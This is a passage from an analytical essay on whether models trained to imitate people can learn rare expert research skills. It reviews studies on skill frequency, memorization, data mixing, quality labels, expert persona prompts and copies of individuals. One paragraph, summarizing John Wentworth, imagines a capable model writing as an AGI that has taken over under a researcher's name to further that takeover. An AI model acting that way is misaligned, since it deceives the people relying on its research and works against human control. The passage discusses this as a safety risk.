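Training lowers the average error over all tokens. Suppose documents are 1,000 tokens long, and one in a million contains a pattern that helps predict ten of its tokens. If learning the pattern cuts the error on each of those tokens from 5 to 0.5, the average error falls by only 0.000000045, because the pattern affects one token in 100 million. Learning something that improves one token in a hundred by 0.01 would lower the average error over 2,000 times as much.

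Common words also account for most of the error in real models. In the OLMo 2 models, 2,500 frequent words account for over 70% of the total error, according to *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025).

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory around this. They suppose that a model's ability consists of many separate skills and facts, each of which the model either has or lacks. It acquires them in order of how often they help prediction. Suppose the k-th most useful skill helps with a share of examples

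pₖ ∝ 1/k^(1+α),

and a model needs τ relevant examples to learn any one skill. Then D training examples will teach it the first n skills, where

n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(1+α)).

One family of open models had a measured α of about 0.083. If the theory is right, doubling the data would increase the number of skills learned by about 90% but cut the error that training can remove by only about 5%. So a model could learn many more rare skills while its average error falls only slightly.

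Suppose the threshold τ is 1,000. A model would need about a billion tokens to learn a pattern that appears in one document per thousand, and a trillion to learn one that appears in one document per million. A trillion tokens is about 3% of the training tokens that *DeepSeek-V4* reports. A habit that appears only in one researcher's 300 papers would never reach the threshold unless developers trained the model on those papers at least four times.

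The real threshold is unknown, and the theory is only partly confirmed. When Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 artificial tasks, the networks learned each task suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent. In language models, however, the error on most tokens fell gradually, perhaps because several skills help to predict each token.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) argues that it makes sense for the time needed to learn a skill to be inversely proportional to the skill's frequency only under the simplest training algorithm. It also considers the possibility that the number of learned skills grows in proportion to training time, in which case models would learn rare skills much sooner. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticizes the theory for treating skills as independent. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews work reporting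 that models tend to learn the parts of a task before the whole, and that broad training can supply what a narrow skill requires. A model that already has the ordinary skills behind an expert's habit might therefore need fewer examples to learn that habit.

### Why small models forget

A small model may never learn a rare pattern, however long it trains. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft et al., 2026) shows this first in a simple mathematical setting. A model has room for a fixed number of features, and it learns those with the highest value of a task's frequency multiplied by the feature's importance to that task.

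Suppose that a common task makes up 99% of the examples and a rare one 1%, and that the j-th feature of each task has an importance of 1/j². Weighted by frequency, the rare task's most important feature scores 0.01, which is less than each of the common task's first nine features. A model with room for only nine features would therefore learn nothing about the rare task, even from unlimited data, and would need room for a tenth to begin learning it.

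Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with invented tasks. In one task, the model had to work out a hidden ordering of 100 tokens from comparisons between pairs. Only the larger models learned the task when it was rare. They could also compare pairs they had not seen, so they had learned the ordering, not just a list of answers. In smaller models, updates from ordinary text erased most of the progress before the next examples arrived.

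Models also did worse when they saw the same number of examples in occasional large groups instead of at a steady rate. Developers with few expert demonstrations should probably spread them throughout training. But the largest model tested was tiny by current standards, so bigger ones may be less sensitive to the timing.

### Learning from a single example

Vitaly Feldman argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that a single example can be valuable, although theories based on average error make it look almost worthless. He defines a learning algorithm as memorizing an example if the trained model gets it right but a model trained without it probably would not. Memorization can be necessary when there are many kinds of rare case, even though it may look like a failure to learn general rules.

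Suppose there are 10,000 rare kinds of problem, and each makes up one case in 100,000, so together they make up 10% of all cases. In a training set of 100,000 cases, about 37% of these kinds will appear exactly once. A learner that treated these single examples as noise would therefore fail to learn kinds that make up about 3.7% of future cases.

A learner that memorizes useful rare examples also has to memorize useless oddities. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, notes that the useful examples look the same as mislabeled ones. If the data contains one case of a leading researcher skipping a standard check, a model can't tell whether she had a good reason or forgot. Feldman's proof also covers only sorting examples into categories, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that it is unclear how far such results apply to typical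 data.

A model may also memorize a text without being able to use it. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on biographies of invented people. When each person had only one biography, in fixed wording, the models could recite it but usually failed to answer questions about the person. When the training data included several rewordings of each biography, with the sentences in different orders, the models could answer most questions. In later experiments, models stored about two bits of information per parameter if they saw each fact 1,000 times, and about one bit if they saw it 100 times.

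Textbooks treat important results this way, but rarely the reasons behind a researcher's choices. Developers could have a language model reword any reasons that researchers did record, but that would be a step toward distillation, and it might lose details that the model doing the rewording doesn't understand.

### Thresholds and the cost of repetition

Developers can also give rare texts more weight. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that a small increase may achieve nothing. The researchers mixed invented biographies like Allen-Zhu and Li's with ordinary web text. When biographies of 1.28 million people made up 30% of the data, a model with 410 million parameters remembered almost none of the facts in them. When they made up 40%, it remembered about 80% of the facts.

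Longer training barely helped below the threshold. A model with 70 million parameters was trained on each of 320,000 biographies about 3,000 times, with biographies making up 20% of the training data, and still memorized almost none of them. Gu and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack. A model with limited capacity stores whatever lowers its average error most, and learning regularities in web text can lower that error more than learning any biography until the biographies become common enough.

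These shares are enormous compared with those of elite papers, but they come from small models that had to learn over a million unrelated facts. The theory depends on how often each fact appears. The lowest frequency at which a model can learn a fact falls as the model grows:

threshold frequency ∝ 1/M^(1+α),

where M is the model's capacity and α describes how fast its error on web text falls with size. In a test with invented biographies, the exponent 1 + α came to about 1.15. A model ten times as large could therefore learn facts about 14 times as rare.

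Adding more of the special data can weaken a model's general ability. For the 410-million-parameter model, a 30% share of biographies lowered average performance on general tests by about two percentage points, without teaching it the biographies. Discarding some of the biographies worked better. When Gu and colleagues kept just over half and repeated them more often, accuracy rose from almost zero to about 40% without much damage to general ability. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was nearly zero.

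They also added very short versions of real Wikipedia biographies, each giving only a name, birth date and occupation. When the short versions totaled 30% as many tokens as the originals, the model learned about twenty times as many facts.

This suggests that a research imitator might learn more from a lot of work by a few outstanding researchers than from a little work by each of hundreds. The comparison isn't exact, because good researchers share many habits, whereas the invented biographies had nothing in common. A habit that all 200 researchers share would appear in up to 60,000 papers, so it would be far easier to learn than one person's peculiarity.

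Heavy repetition can also damage a model's general ability. In 2022 Danny Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic found that repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times, so that it made up 10% of the training tokens, made a model with 800 million parameters perform like one half its size. Repeating the papers of 200 leading researchers 100 times would make up only about 0.16% of a run of 32 trillion tokens, so the damage should be much smaller. A more likely problem is that the model would memorize the papers without learning to do similar work.

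### Are rare skills like rare facts?

A founding year has to appear somewhere in the training data, because it can't be worked out from other facts. But a rare skill might be a new combination of common ones. In the example of the unstable training run, opening the faulty batch requires knowing that files can become corrupted, that bad data can destabilize a network, and how to find the batch the network was processing. Plenty of ordinary text covers each of these.

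Li's results support a distinction between facts and skills. Between 2023 and 2026, the factual recall of open models of a given size did not measurably improve. Over a similar period, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about two percentage points a month at a fixed size. So developers found ways to fit more reasoning ability, but not more facts, into the same number of parameters. But their methods included RL and distillation, so imitating people does not explain all of the improvement.

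Skills can have thresholds too. Gu and colleagues took a collection of mathematical web pages and replaced those that mentioned slopes with clear examples of calculating a slope from two points. Small models learned almost nothing from the examples until their size or the share of mathematical text passed a threshold. Huang and colleagues' ordering task was also a skill, and small models failed to learn it when it was rare. Neither experiment let a model build the skill from others it had already learned well.

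No training set can cover every combination of skills, so models have to combine skills in ways they have never seen. A thousand skills can form about 500,000 pairs and over eight trillion groups of five. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* summarizes a theory by Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal (2023), in which a fall in a model's average error implies that it has improved at combinations of skills as well as at single skills. Rare examples may also help. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can use what it has memorized from them as parts of new combinations.

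Experiments have given mixed results. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The training examples included "jump" only by itself, and the networks then got about 1% of commands such as "jump twice" right. In 2023 the same researchers trained a network on many small puzzles, each of which gave words new meanings and required the network to combine them. It handled the "jump" commands almost perfectly, but failed when the correct answer was longer than any in its training.

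Large language models do better with combinations of writing skills. In 2023 Dingli Yu and colleagues asked models to write a few sentences on a given topic using several named skills at once, such as metaphor and a particular kind of faulty argument. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, although it had probably never seen most of the combinations. In a follow-up study, smaller models trained on texts combining two or three skills became better at combining four or five. The training texts came from GPT-4, so this was distillation, but it shows that practice at combining a few skills can help models combine more.

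Without intermediate steps, models can also fail to combine things they know, even when the combination looks trivial. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 could recall 83% of its stored facts when a question followed the order of the original text, but 74% when the question reversed it. The gap shrank to about two percentage points when the model reasoned first. Abreu and colleagues' models did much better at joining two facts when they could write down the first one.

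In all these tests, the question or command specified what the model should combine. A researcher usually has to work that out, and a thousand skills and ideas form about 166 million groups of three, nearly all of them useless. So the experiments make it plausible that an imitator could carry out an unusual research plan without having seen one like it, but they provide much less evidence that it could come up with such a plan.

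A model may still be able to learn some of the judgment behind a good plan, because many researchers share the same habits, such as trying the simplest case first or distrusting a result that looks too good. These habits are much more common in text than any particular discovery, and a model could apply them to new problems. Ways of choosing problems and ideas that are nearly unique to one researcher would be much harder to learn, because a model would have few examples and might treat them as noise.

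## Can a model be told to work like the best?

A model may have learned some of the best researchers' habits and still rarely use them, because it imitates everyone in its data. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that getting better work out of a smart enough model could be as simple as asking it what a person "with great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do, even if no such person exists. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said the data of regular people. He argued that a model has to work out the thoughts behind people's words to predict them well, and that it could then guess how someone with far greater mental ability would behave. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

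This goes further than getting a model to reproduce the best work in its data, which is what most experiments have tested.

### A post from the year 2050

John Wentworth considers a similar request in a post that begins, "What if we just simulate a bunch of alignment researchers". He calls this easily the best of the "Dumb Alignment Ideas". He assumes that training really produces an imitator and not something with hidden goals. In that case, the simulated researchers would do no worse than the real ones and could work faster. A system that imitated them well would also have intentions about as good as theirs.

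His first doubt is that predicting what researchers will write is different from simulating them. An ideal simulation would run copies of their minds in a stable environment for a long time. In practice, someone would prompt a language model for a johnswentworth post from the year 2050. If the model can't go far beyond its data, it will produce the sort of thing he already writes. If it can go very far, it may predict that an AGI will have taken over by 2050, and write what that AGI would publish under his name, perhaps to help bring about the takeover. Nobody knows how wide the range of ability between these two failures is. Prompting for a post from the near future is safer but gains less.

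The user could ask for a post from a future without a takeover. Wentworth measures in bits how far such a request narrows the set of possible futures, with each bit halving the set. If the model assigns a 1 in 32 chance to humanity surviving AGI, the request narrows the set by 5 bits. If the chance is one in a million, it narrows the set by 20 bits. In most of the futures that remain, something stranger happened first, such as a nuclear war or an asteroid strike, and almost none contain researchers working in peace. A prompt can only select among futures that are possible under the model, so reaching a peaceful one might require changing the model's internals.

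Wentworth concludes that imitation provides only a limited number of bits, and that it helps mainly when people are already close to a solution. He also uses bits to measure how far past its data a model has to go. A commenter objected that an unlikely request can be easy. A particular sequence of thirty days' weather might have odds of one in a billion, but any model could describe it. The commenter is right that bits are a flawed measure of this distance, but solving alignment is hard as well as unlikely, so Wentworth's conclusion mostly holds.

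Another commenter proposed keeping the date almost fixed. The model would predict what a researcher writes today, then what the same researcher would write if they woke up today with those notes already on their desk, and so on, with occasional checks against the real person. This removes much of the danger of asking about the future. But the notes would soon contain ideas that nobody has written about, and the model would again be working outside its training data.

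Despite his doubts, Wentworth thinks that if a very capable model were about to arrive and nobody could delay it, people should ask it for alignment research from the future. He thinks they should start with the near future and read each result before asking for more.

### What a label can do

Giving a model information such as a quality label, so that it predicts what would follow given that information, is called conditioning. Suppose that 0.1% of papers are elite, and that developers put a "highly cited" label on 80% of those and 5% of the rest. A user then asks the model for a highly cited paper. By Bayes' rule,

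P(elite | label) = (0.8 × 0.001) / (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 1.6%.

In a million papers, 800 elite ones and about 50,000 others would carry the label. Given the label, a perfect imitator would write something like an elite paper 1.6% of the time, sixteen times as often as without it. A low temperature would probably make elite papers even rarer, because 98% of the labeled papers are ordinary. Drawing many samples works better. Fifty would include at least one elite paper about 55% of the time, compared with 5% without the label, though someone would still have to recognize it among the others.

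More labels help if they carry separate information. With labels of the same strength, about 20% of papers that had two would be elite, and about 80% of papers that had three. Three real labels would achieve less, because citations, prizes and publication in prestigious journals all depend partly on fame. Reducing false positives also helps. If a single label were applied to only 0.1% of ordinary papers, 44% of labeled papers would be elite.

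People also have to decide which work deserves a label. Experts can often say which of two papers is better, so they can label existing work by rank. But if Cohen and Hutter are right that people can't generally recognize optimal planning, nobody can reliably label a paper as the best possible.

### Labels in training data

Developers can attach some labels without judging anything. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) put the name of the source website in front of each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way did as well on ten standard tests as one trained the ordinary way on 50% more text.

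The labels also gave users some control. On a test of common sense, the model got 54.7% of questions right when the prompt named no source, 53.6% when it named the message board 4chan, and 60.9% when it named a trivia site. Invented websites with suitable names helped too. But across all ten tests, choosing a suitable name raised the average by only half a point. Further experiments, some with scrambled web addresses, suggested that the labels work mainly by grouping documents from the same source. If so, developers might be able to label documents by research group without first deciding which groups are good.

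Labels can have a drawback, because a model that can read the label during training gets less practice at inferring the same information from a few words of text. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels improved results on long prompts but not on short ones.

A label can also have little effect on a model. In *ChessGPT* (2023), a language model trained on chess games and writing about chess barely changed its choice of moves when the prompt gave the players different ratings. It may have learned one average way of playing for players at every rating.

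Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, made ratings harder to ignore. They trained a model called Allie on 91 million human games, chosen so that strong and weak players were about equally represented, and put both players' ratings at the start of each game. They represented each rating as a blend of a "weak" signal for 500 and a "strong" one for 3000, rather than as a separate label, so that the model could learn from similar ratings. When Allie also searched through possible continuations before moving, it matched opponents rated from 1000 to 2600 to within 49 points on average. Without search, it matched them much less well, including those rated 2500. Specifying the rating of the player to imitate doesn't give a model the calculation that such a player does between moves.

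### Asking for a high score

A label can also describe how well things turned out. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a model on records of games and simulated robots. At each step, the record gave the total reward still to come, then the situation, then the action taken:

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

The model learned to predict the actions. To use it, Chen and colleagues entered a high target for R₁. After each action, they subtracted the reward the model had earned and used the remainder as the next target. Most of the demonstrators were AI systems, but the method never trains on the model's own attempts, so developers could use it for pure imitation if they had scores for human work.

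The benefit of the reward labels depended on how much the data varied in quality. The models were tested on three simulated walking and running tasks, scored so that an expert would get 100. When all the data came from one mediocre system, the model averaged 61 with or without the labels. When the data included everything a system had done while learning to reach a mediocre level, ordinary imitation averaged 23 and the labeled model averaged 62, so the labels had made up for the early failures in the data. Research papers and logs vary widely in quality, so they probably resemble the second case.

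Outcomes in research also depend on luck, which causes trouble. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show this with a choice between a safe option that always pays 1 and two gambles that lose money on average. The demonstrators choose each option a third of the time. One gamble pays 1 half the time but has an average result of −2.5. Among the records that ended with a payment of 1, two thirds took the safe option and one third took this gamble. A model asked for a payment of 1 will therefore gamble a third of the time, for an average result of

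2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17.

More data would not help, because the model would still imitate gamblers who had been lucky. In the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, a model trained on ordinary reward labels reached 57% of the best possible score.

Paster and colleagues solve this by grouping records so that the groups reflect what the demonstrator did but not how chance events turned out. They then label each record with its group's average result. In the gambling example, every record of a bad gamble gets a bad label, even if the gamble paid off. The new labels raised the score in the game 2048 from 57% to 81%, and in Connect Four from 80% to 99%.

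Citation counts have the same problem. In the physicists' records analyzed by Sinatra and colleagues, a single paper's citations depended much more on luck than on its author's ability. If a paper has ten times the typical number of citations, the best guess from their estimates is that its author has about 1.5 times the typical ability and that luck multiplied the result by about 6.5. An author's average over 50 papers is much more informative, because about 92% of the variation in such averages would come from ability. Labeling papers by their author's record would therefore help a model to imitate able people instead of lucky papers. But it would also give a paper less credit for an unusually good choice of problem, which that analysis counts as luck.

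Imitating people whose gambles succeeded may not always be bad. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that asking a model for a high return favors actions with a good chance of a very high result over actions with the best average. That preference might be close to what a research group wants when a failed project takes a few weeks and a breakthrough is worth years of work, but it would be a poor way to decide whether an AI system is safe to run.

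### Working out who is good

Developers may be able to do without quality labels altogether. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, told their model only who had produced each demonstration. The model assumes that there is one best way to act, π*, and that each person follows it some of the time and otherwise acts at random. The probability that person i takes action a in situation s is then

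ρ π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ)/A,

where A is the number of possible actions and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the person's expertise in that kind of situation. Training finds the values of π* and ρ that best explain the data. If three people usually agree and a fourth does something different every time, the best explanation is that the fourth has low expertise, and the model learns little from that person.

The method beat its competitors in 21 of 23 settings. In one simulated task where only one of ten demonstrators was competent, the model scored 0.91, compared with 0.18 for ordinary imitation. Beliaev and colleagues also tried it on chess endgames played by people, whom they had divided into five groups by rating. The model ranked the groups correctly without being given the ratings, although its estimates for the top two groups were almost identical.

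This is a more refined version of the voting that happens at a low temperature, and it has the same weakness. It treats mistakes as random, so people who share a mistake look like experts because they agree. In the early 1980s, such a model would probably have rated most doctors as highly expert on stomach ulcers and given a low rating to Marshall and Warren, who were right. It should be better at finding researchers who make few careless errors than those with unusual but correct ideas.

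### Can one prompt reach everything a model knows?

All these methods assume that the right prompt can draw out the model's best abilities. Gwern Branwen and Chris van Merwijk, who both write about AI, disagreed about this in an online discussion. Branwen argued that a large model has read more of Wikipedia and the scientific literature, and learned more programming languages, than any person, and that people can use many prompts to draw out more knowledge than any individual has. If nobody could ever use all of that knowledge together, even with further training, the amount usable at one time would always have to happen to match what one human knows.

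Van Merwijk replied that the limit might apply only to a single prompt. The model might use some of its knowledge only when the text sounds like, for example, an American gun rights activist. A prompt that brings out one person's knowledge would then keep the model from using another's, although fine-tuning might quickly fix this. He said he had thought about it for less than an hour. Branwen thought the question should be settled by measurement, for example by asking a Decision Transformer for the highest possible reward and seeing what it does.

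Branwen seems to have been right about facts. Current models answer questions about law and chemistry in the same conversation without having to sound like a lawyer or a chemist. But their developers have further trained them to answer helpfully, and both men expected that kind of training to help. A model that has only learned to predict text can behave more as van Merwijk suggested.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small model on 16 million human chess games, written as text without ratings. He did not train the model to judge players, but a simple classifier applied to its internal activity could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 about 90% of the time. Estimating skill helps the model predict the next move.

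Karvonen then had the model play from positions reached by 20 random moves. Its win rate against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. The classifier labeled 99.4% of such games as played by weak players, so the model was probably playing badly because it was predicting the moves of weak players. To correct this, Karvonen averaged the model's internal activity over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average for 2,000 games by weak players, and added the difference to the model's activity as it played. The win rate rose to 43.2%.

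From the normal starting position, the same change raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Karvonen suggests that the model was already weaker than the average player in its data, so it had little unused ability. The change recovered skill that the random moves had hidden, but it added almost no new skill.

Similarly, a predictor given a confused research log full of failed attempts may continue in the same way, even if it could do much better. Removing signs of poor work from the prompt might help more than adding praise for the imaginary author.

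### Telling a model that it is an expert

Many users take Sutskever's idea literally and begin a prompt with a line such as "You are an expert in physics". Tests of this on recent models have given modest and inconsistent results. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tried it with nine open models on 27 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the prompt helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tests. Adding irrelevant details, such as a name or a favorite color, sometimes lowered a model's score by almost 30 percentage points.

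*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found that short expert prompts lowered accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test from 71.6% to 68.0%, and longer ones lowered it to 66.3%. One small model correctly worked out the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when told to be a math expert. Expert prompts did improve writing, format and refusals of harmful requests. Models that had learned to reason from another model's outputs did better at reasoning, coding and science with almost any persona, whether or not it matched the subject, so the prompt's added length may have helped more than the expertise it described.

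Open-ended tasks are closer to research. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee et al., 2026) tested eight models on the same tasks with and without a professional role. A language model judged the answers. With a role, scores for expert depth rose by about 8 points out of 100 for GPT-5.4 and by 18 to 20 for four sizes of Qwen3.5, but did not improve for Claude Sonnet 4.6. All eight models scored 17 to 30 points lower on following exact instructions, such as a word limit. The gains in depth are encouraging, but they may partly reflect expert style, since the judge only read the answers.

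Such prompts may also make a model more original. The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) reports that telling a model to act as a scientist significantly raised its scores on psychological tests of creativity, though these tests don't measure whether an idea would work.

Developers had already trained almost all these models to give good answers, often with reward, so the prompt had less room to improve their answers than it would with a pure imitator, which might otherwise write like an average internet user. The weak results are therefore better evidence about how to use current products than about Sutskever's claim.

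### Going past the highest label

A user could ask Allie to play like someone rated 3500, far above any human. The formula that blends its two signals would then give 1.2 times the strong signal minus 0.2 times the weak one. But nothing in training determines what the model should do with that input. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* makes the same point about returns far above any in the data. Allie might play better, play the same, or break down.

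Chen and colleagues report one success, in the Atari game Seaquest. When they asked their model for higher scores than any in its training data, it achieved them. But the data came from poor play, and the model's average score was about 2.5% of a professional player's. Beating weak demonstrators is much easier than beating the best people in a field, as the chess results on low temperatures also showed.

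There is better evidence that a model can combine strengths. Chen and colleagues trained a model on random walks through a small network of points, with a penalty for every step. When they asked for the best return, it found the shortest route to the goal, even though no demonstrator had been trying to. This worked because even a long walk can end with a short stretch to the goal, and the model learned which step to take from each point. Beliaev and colleagues used three demonstrators, each skilled at a different task and almost random in the other two. Their model scored 0.70 across the three tasks, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator. When the demonstrators acted well half the time in their weaker tasks, the model no longer beat the best of them.

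An imitator might similarly combine one scientist's choice of problems with another's careful experiments and outperform both. That would make part of Sutskever's claim true, even if no single step were better than the best human example. To get better steps as well, developers could reward a model for ideas that it expects to be highly cited, as *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) does, but that is no longer pure imitation.

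Developers could test the rest of the claim directly by leaving the best work out of training and then asking the model to produce work that good. In chess, they could train a model only on labeled games by players rated below 2000, ask it to play like someone rated 2500, and measure its strength. They could do the same with graded research papers, and have experts compare the results with the papers left out of training. Testing whether a model can go beyond the best existing papers would be harder, because the experts would have to recognize work better than any they had seen.

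## Can a model copy one particular researcher?

A prompt can name a person, such as Carlsmith's Bob, instead of a quality grade. If the copy is good enough, developers can use Bob's judgment without defining good research. Most experiments so far have copied people who aren't scientists. Copies of writers imitate their prose convincingly. Copies meant to predict a person's choices have had mixed results, and do worst in situations the person's records don't cover.

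### A philosopher and thirty literary authors

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on about 3 million tokens by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. That is about as much text as a very productive scientist's 300 papers. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and to the model. The model answered each question four times, and the researchers didn't pick out its best answers. They then asked people to find Dennett's answer among the five. Twenty-five experts on his work succeeded 51% of the time. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and the researchers had expected the experts to reach 80%. On two of the questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

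Some of the model's answers were quite unlike Dennett's, and a newer model would probably do better. But the test mostly measures whether the model sounds like Dennett on subjects he had written about for decades. It can't show whether the model would have thought of his arguments before he published them.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short excerpts and paired each one with a description of its content, so the model learned to turn a description into the author's prose. They then tested each model by giving it the description of a passage they had left out of training. Writers from leading American creative-writing programs wrote imitations from the same description, with sample excerpts as a guide.

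When 28 of these writers judged the results without knowing who wrote them, they chose the fine-tuned model's version about 74% of the time for likeness to the author and 58% of the time for quality. Models given only a prompt and sample excerpts did far worse, at about 29% for likeness and 27% for quality (calculated from their odds ratios). How much an author had written made almost no difference. The median cost was $81 per author, enough for about 3 million tokens of training at the price paid, so one person's published work seems to be enough to learn a style.

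The model competed against other imitators, not the authors, and worked from a description of what should happen in the passage. The equivalent in research would be a model that is given Bob's idea and results and writes the paper as he would have, but most of the reason for copying Bob is to get the ideas and results he would produce.

### Predicting what people will answer

Copying a survey respondent means predicting that person's answers, which is closer to copying judgment. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,052 Americans and had an AI system interview each of them for about two hours. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 reads a person's records and predicts their answers to other questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes.

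| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| The person's age, sex, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same records, with a smaller model fine-tuned on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

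The interview and surveys together closed about 65% of the gap between a demographic guess and the person's own consistency. But they did not help predict people's choices in five games played for real money. The average error was 0.29 with the full records, 0.27 with demographics alone, and 0.28 from predicting the group's average for everyone. How people describe themselves may be a poor guide to what they do when something is at stake. An interview with Bob about how he chooses projects could have the same weakness, and a record of the projects he chose and rejected would probably be more useful.

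A larger test in new situations was much less encouraging. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with the same people, measuring 164 outcomes such as whether they would share a particular article. They scored accuracy by how close the copy's answer was to the person's on the scale provided. Copies given the full answers scored 0.748, copies given only demographic facts scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. The full answers helped somewhat in telling people apart, but the correlation between copies and people was still weak, averaging 0.20 compared with 0.15 for demographics alone.

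The two studies used different models and measures, but their different questions probably explain much of the difference in results. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain the answers to about one in ten of their survey questions and give some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about topics that the earlier answers barely covered. Researchers keep facing situations that nobody has described before, so the result from Peng and colleagues is probably the better guide to how well a model can copy a researcher.

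Average accuracy can also hide a failure to copy unusual people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict personality scores, and found that many models made nearly the same predictions for everyone. Such predictions have a low average error because most people score near the average. An exceptional researcher is interesting for making choices that others would not, and a copy like this would get those choices wrong.

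### Fifteen choices between proposals

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, tried to learn one researcher's taste from just 15 choices between pairs of research proposals. Their method has three stages:

1. A language model scores each proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth, using only information available at the time of the proposal.
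2. A panel of language models judges which of two proposals was better, with access to what happened later, such as results and citations. The system learns to reach the same verdicts from the proposals alone, which gives it a general taste that belongs to nobody in particular.
3. The researcher's 15 choices adjust the weight of each criterion for that person, and can add rules for particular kinds of proposal.

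To predict a choice between proposals A and B, the system computes

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆ + adjustments from the rules,

where each x is A's score on a criterion minus B's, and each w is the weight that the researcher seems to give that criterion. It predicts A if U is positive. Say that A scores two points higher on novelty and one point lower on generality, and the proposals are otherwise equal. For a researcher with weights of 1 for novelty and 0.5 for generality, U is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the prediction is A. For a colleague with weights of 0.2 and 1, it is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so the prediction is B.

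To test the system, seven researchers in quantum algorithms each made ten more choices. The system scored 69.3% on an accuracy measure that gives more weight to confident choices and requires the same prediction whichever proposal comes first. The best competing method scored 64.2%, and a model given the 15 choices in its prompt scored 47.9%.

However, accuracy was already 68.0% using the general taste from the second stage, without any information about the individual. With only 70 test choices, the improvement is about one more correct prediction, which could easily be chance. Learning about individuals helped more in two other tests. For 50 simulated researchers based on the publication records of prominent quantum scientists, it raised accuracy from 53.7% to 58.8%. With a weaker language model, accuracy on the seven real researchers rose from 53.8% with no choices to 61.3% after 15, although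 it was higher after 13.

*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected far more data per person. Two doctoral students each rated 2,000 AI-generated research ideas on a scale from −2 to 2, and a separate model was trained to predict each student's ratings. On pairs of ideas for new research requests, the models picked the idea their own student preferred 76.6% and 80.0% of the time. For the same two students, the model trained on the other student's ratings was right almost as often, 74.7% and 74.6% of the time, so most of what the models learned was taste the students shared. That shared taste still differed from the preferences reflected in commercial language models' ratings, because models trained on those ratings predicted the students' preferences only 46% to 67% of the time.

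The team then used the predicted ratings as a reward to train a small model to write new ideas, so the finished system is not a pure imitator. The students preferred its ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in 19 and 17 of 30 comparisons. If they had chosen at random, results at least that favorable would occur about 10% and 29% of the time. Using the predicted ratings only to choose among a model's ideas would be closer to pure imitation, but seems to work less well. In a version of the system built around a language model's preferences, the top-rated of eight ideas from the untrained model lost to the trained model's idea in 60 of 76 comparisons, exactly as often as a single idea with no selection.

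These projects modeled what researchers liked, but nobody tested whether the preferred ideas worked. A perfect model of a student's preferences would reproduce the student's mistakes. The results do suggest a more efficient way to use a leading researcher's time, since choosing between two proposals takes much less effort than writing one. Such choices would be most informative when the researcher disagrees with colleagues and later turns out to be right.

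### Manner and ability

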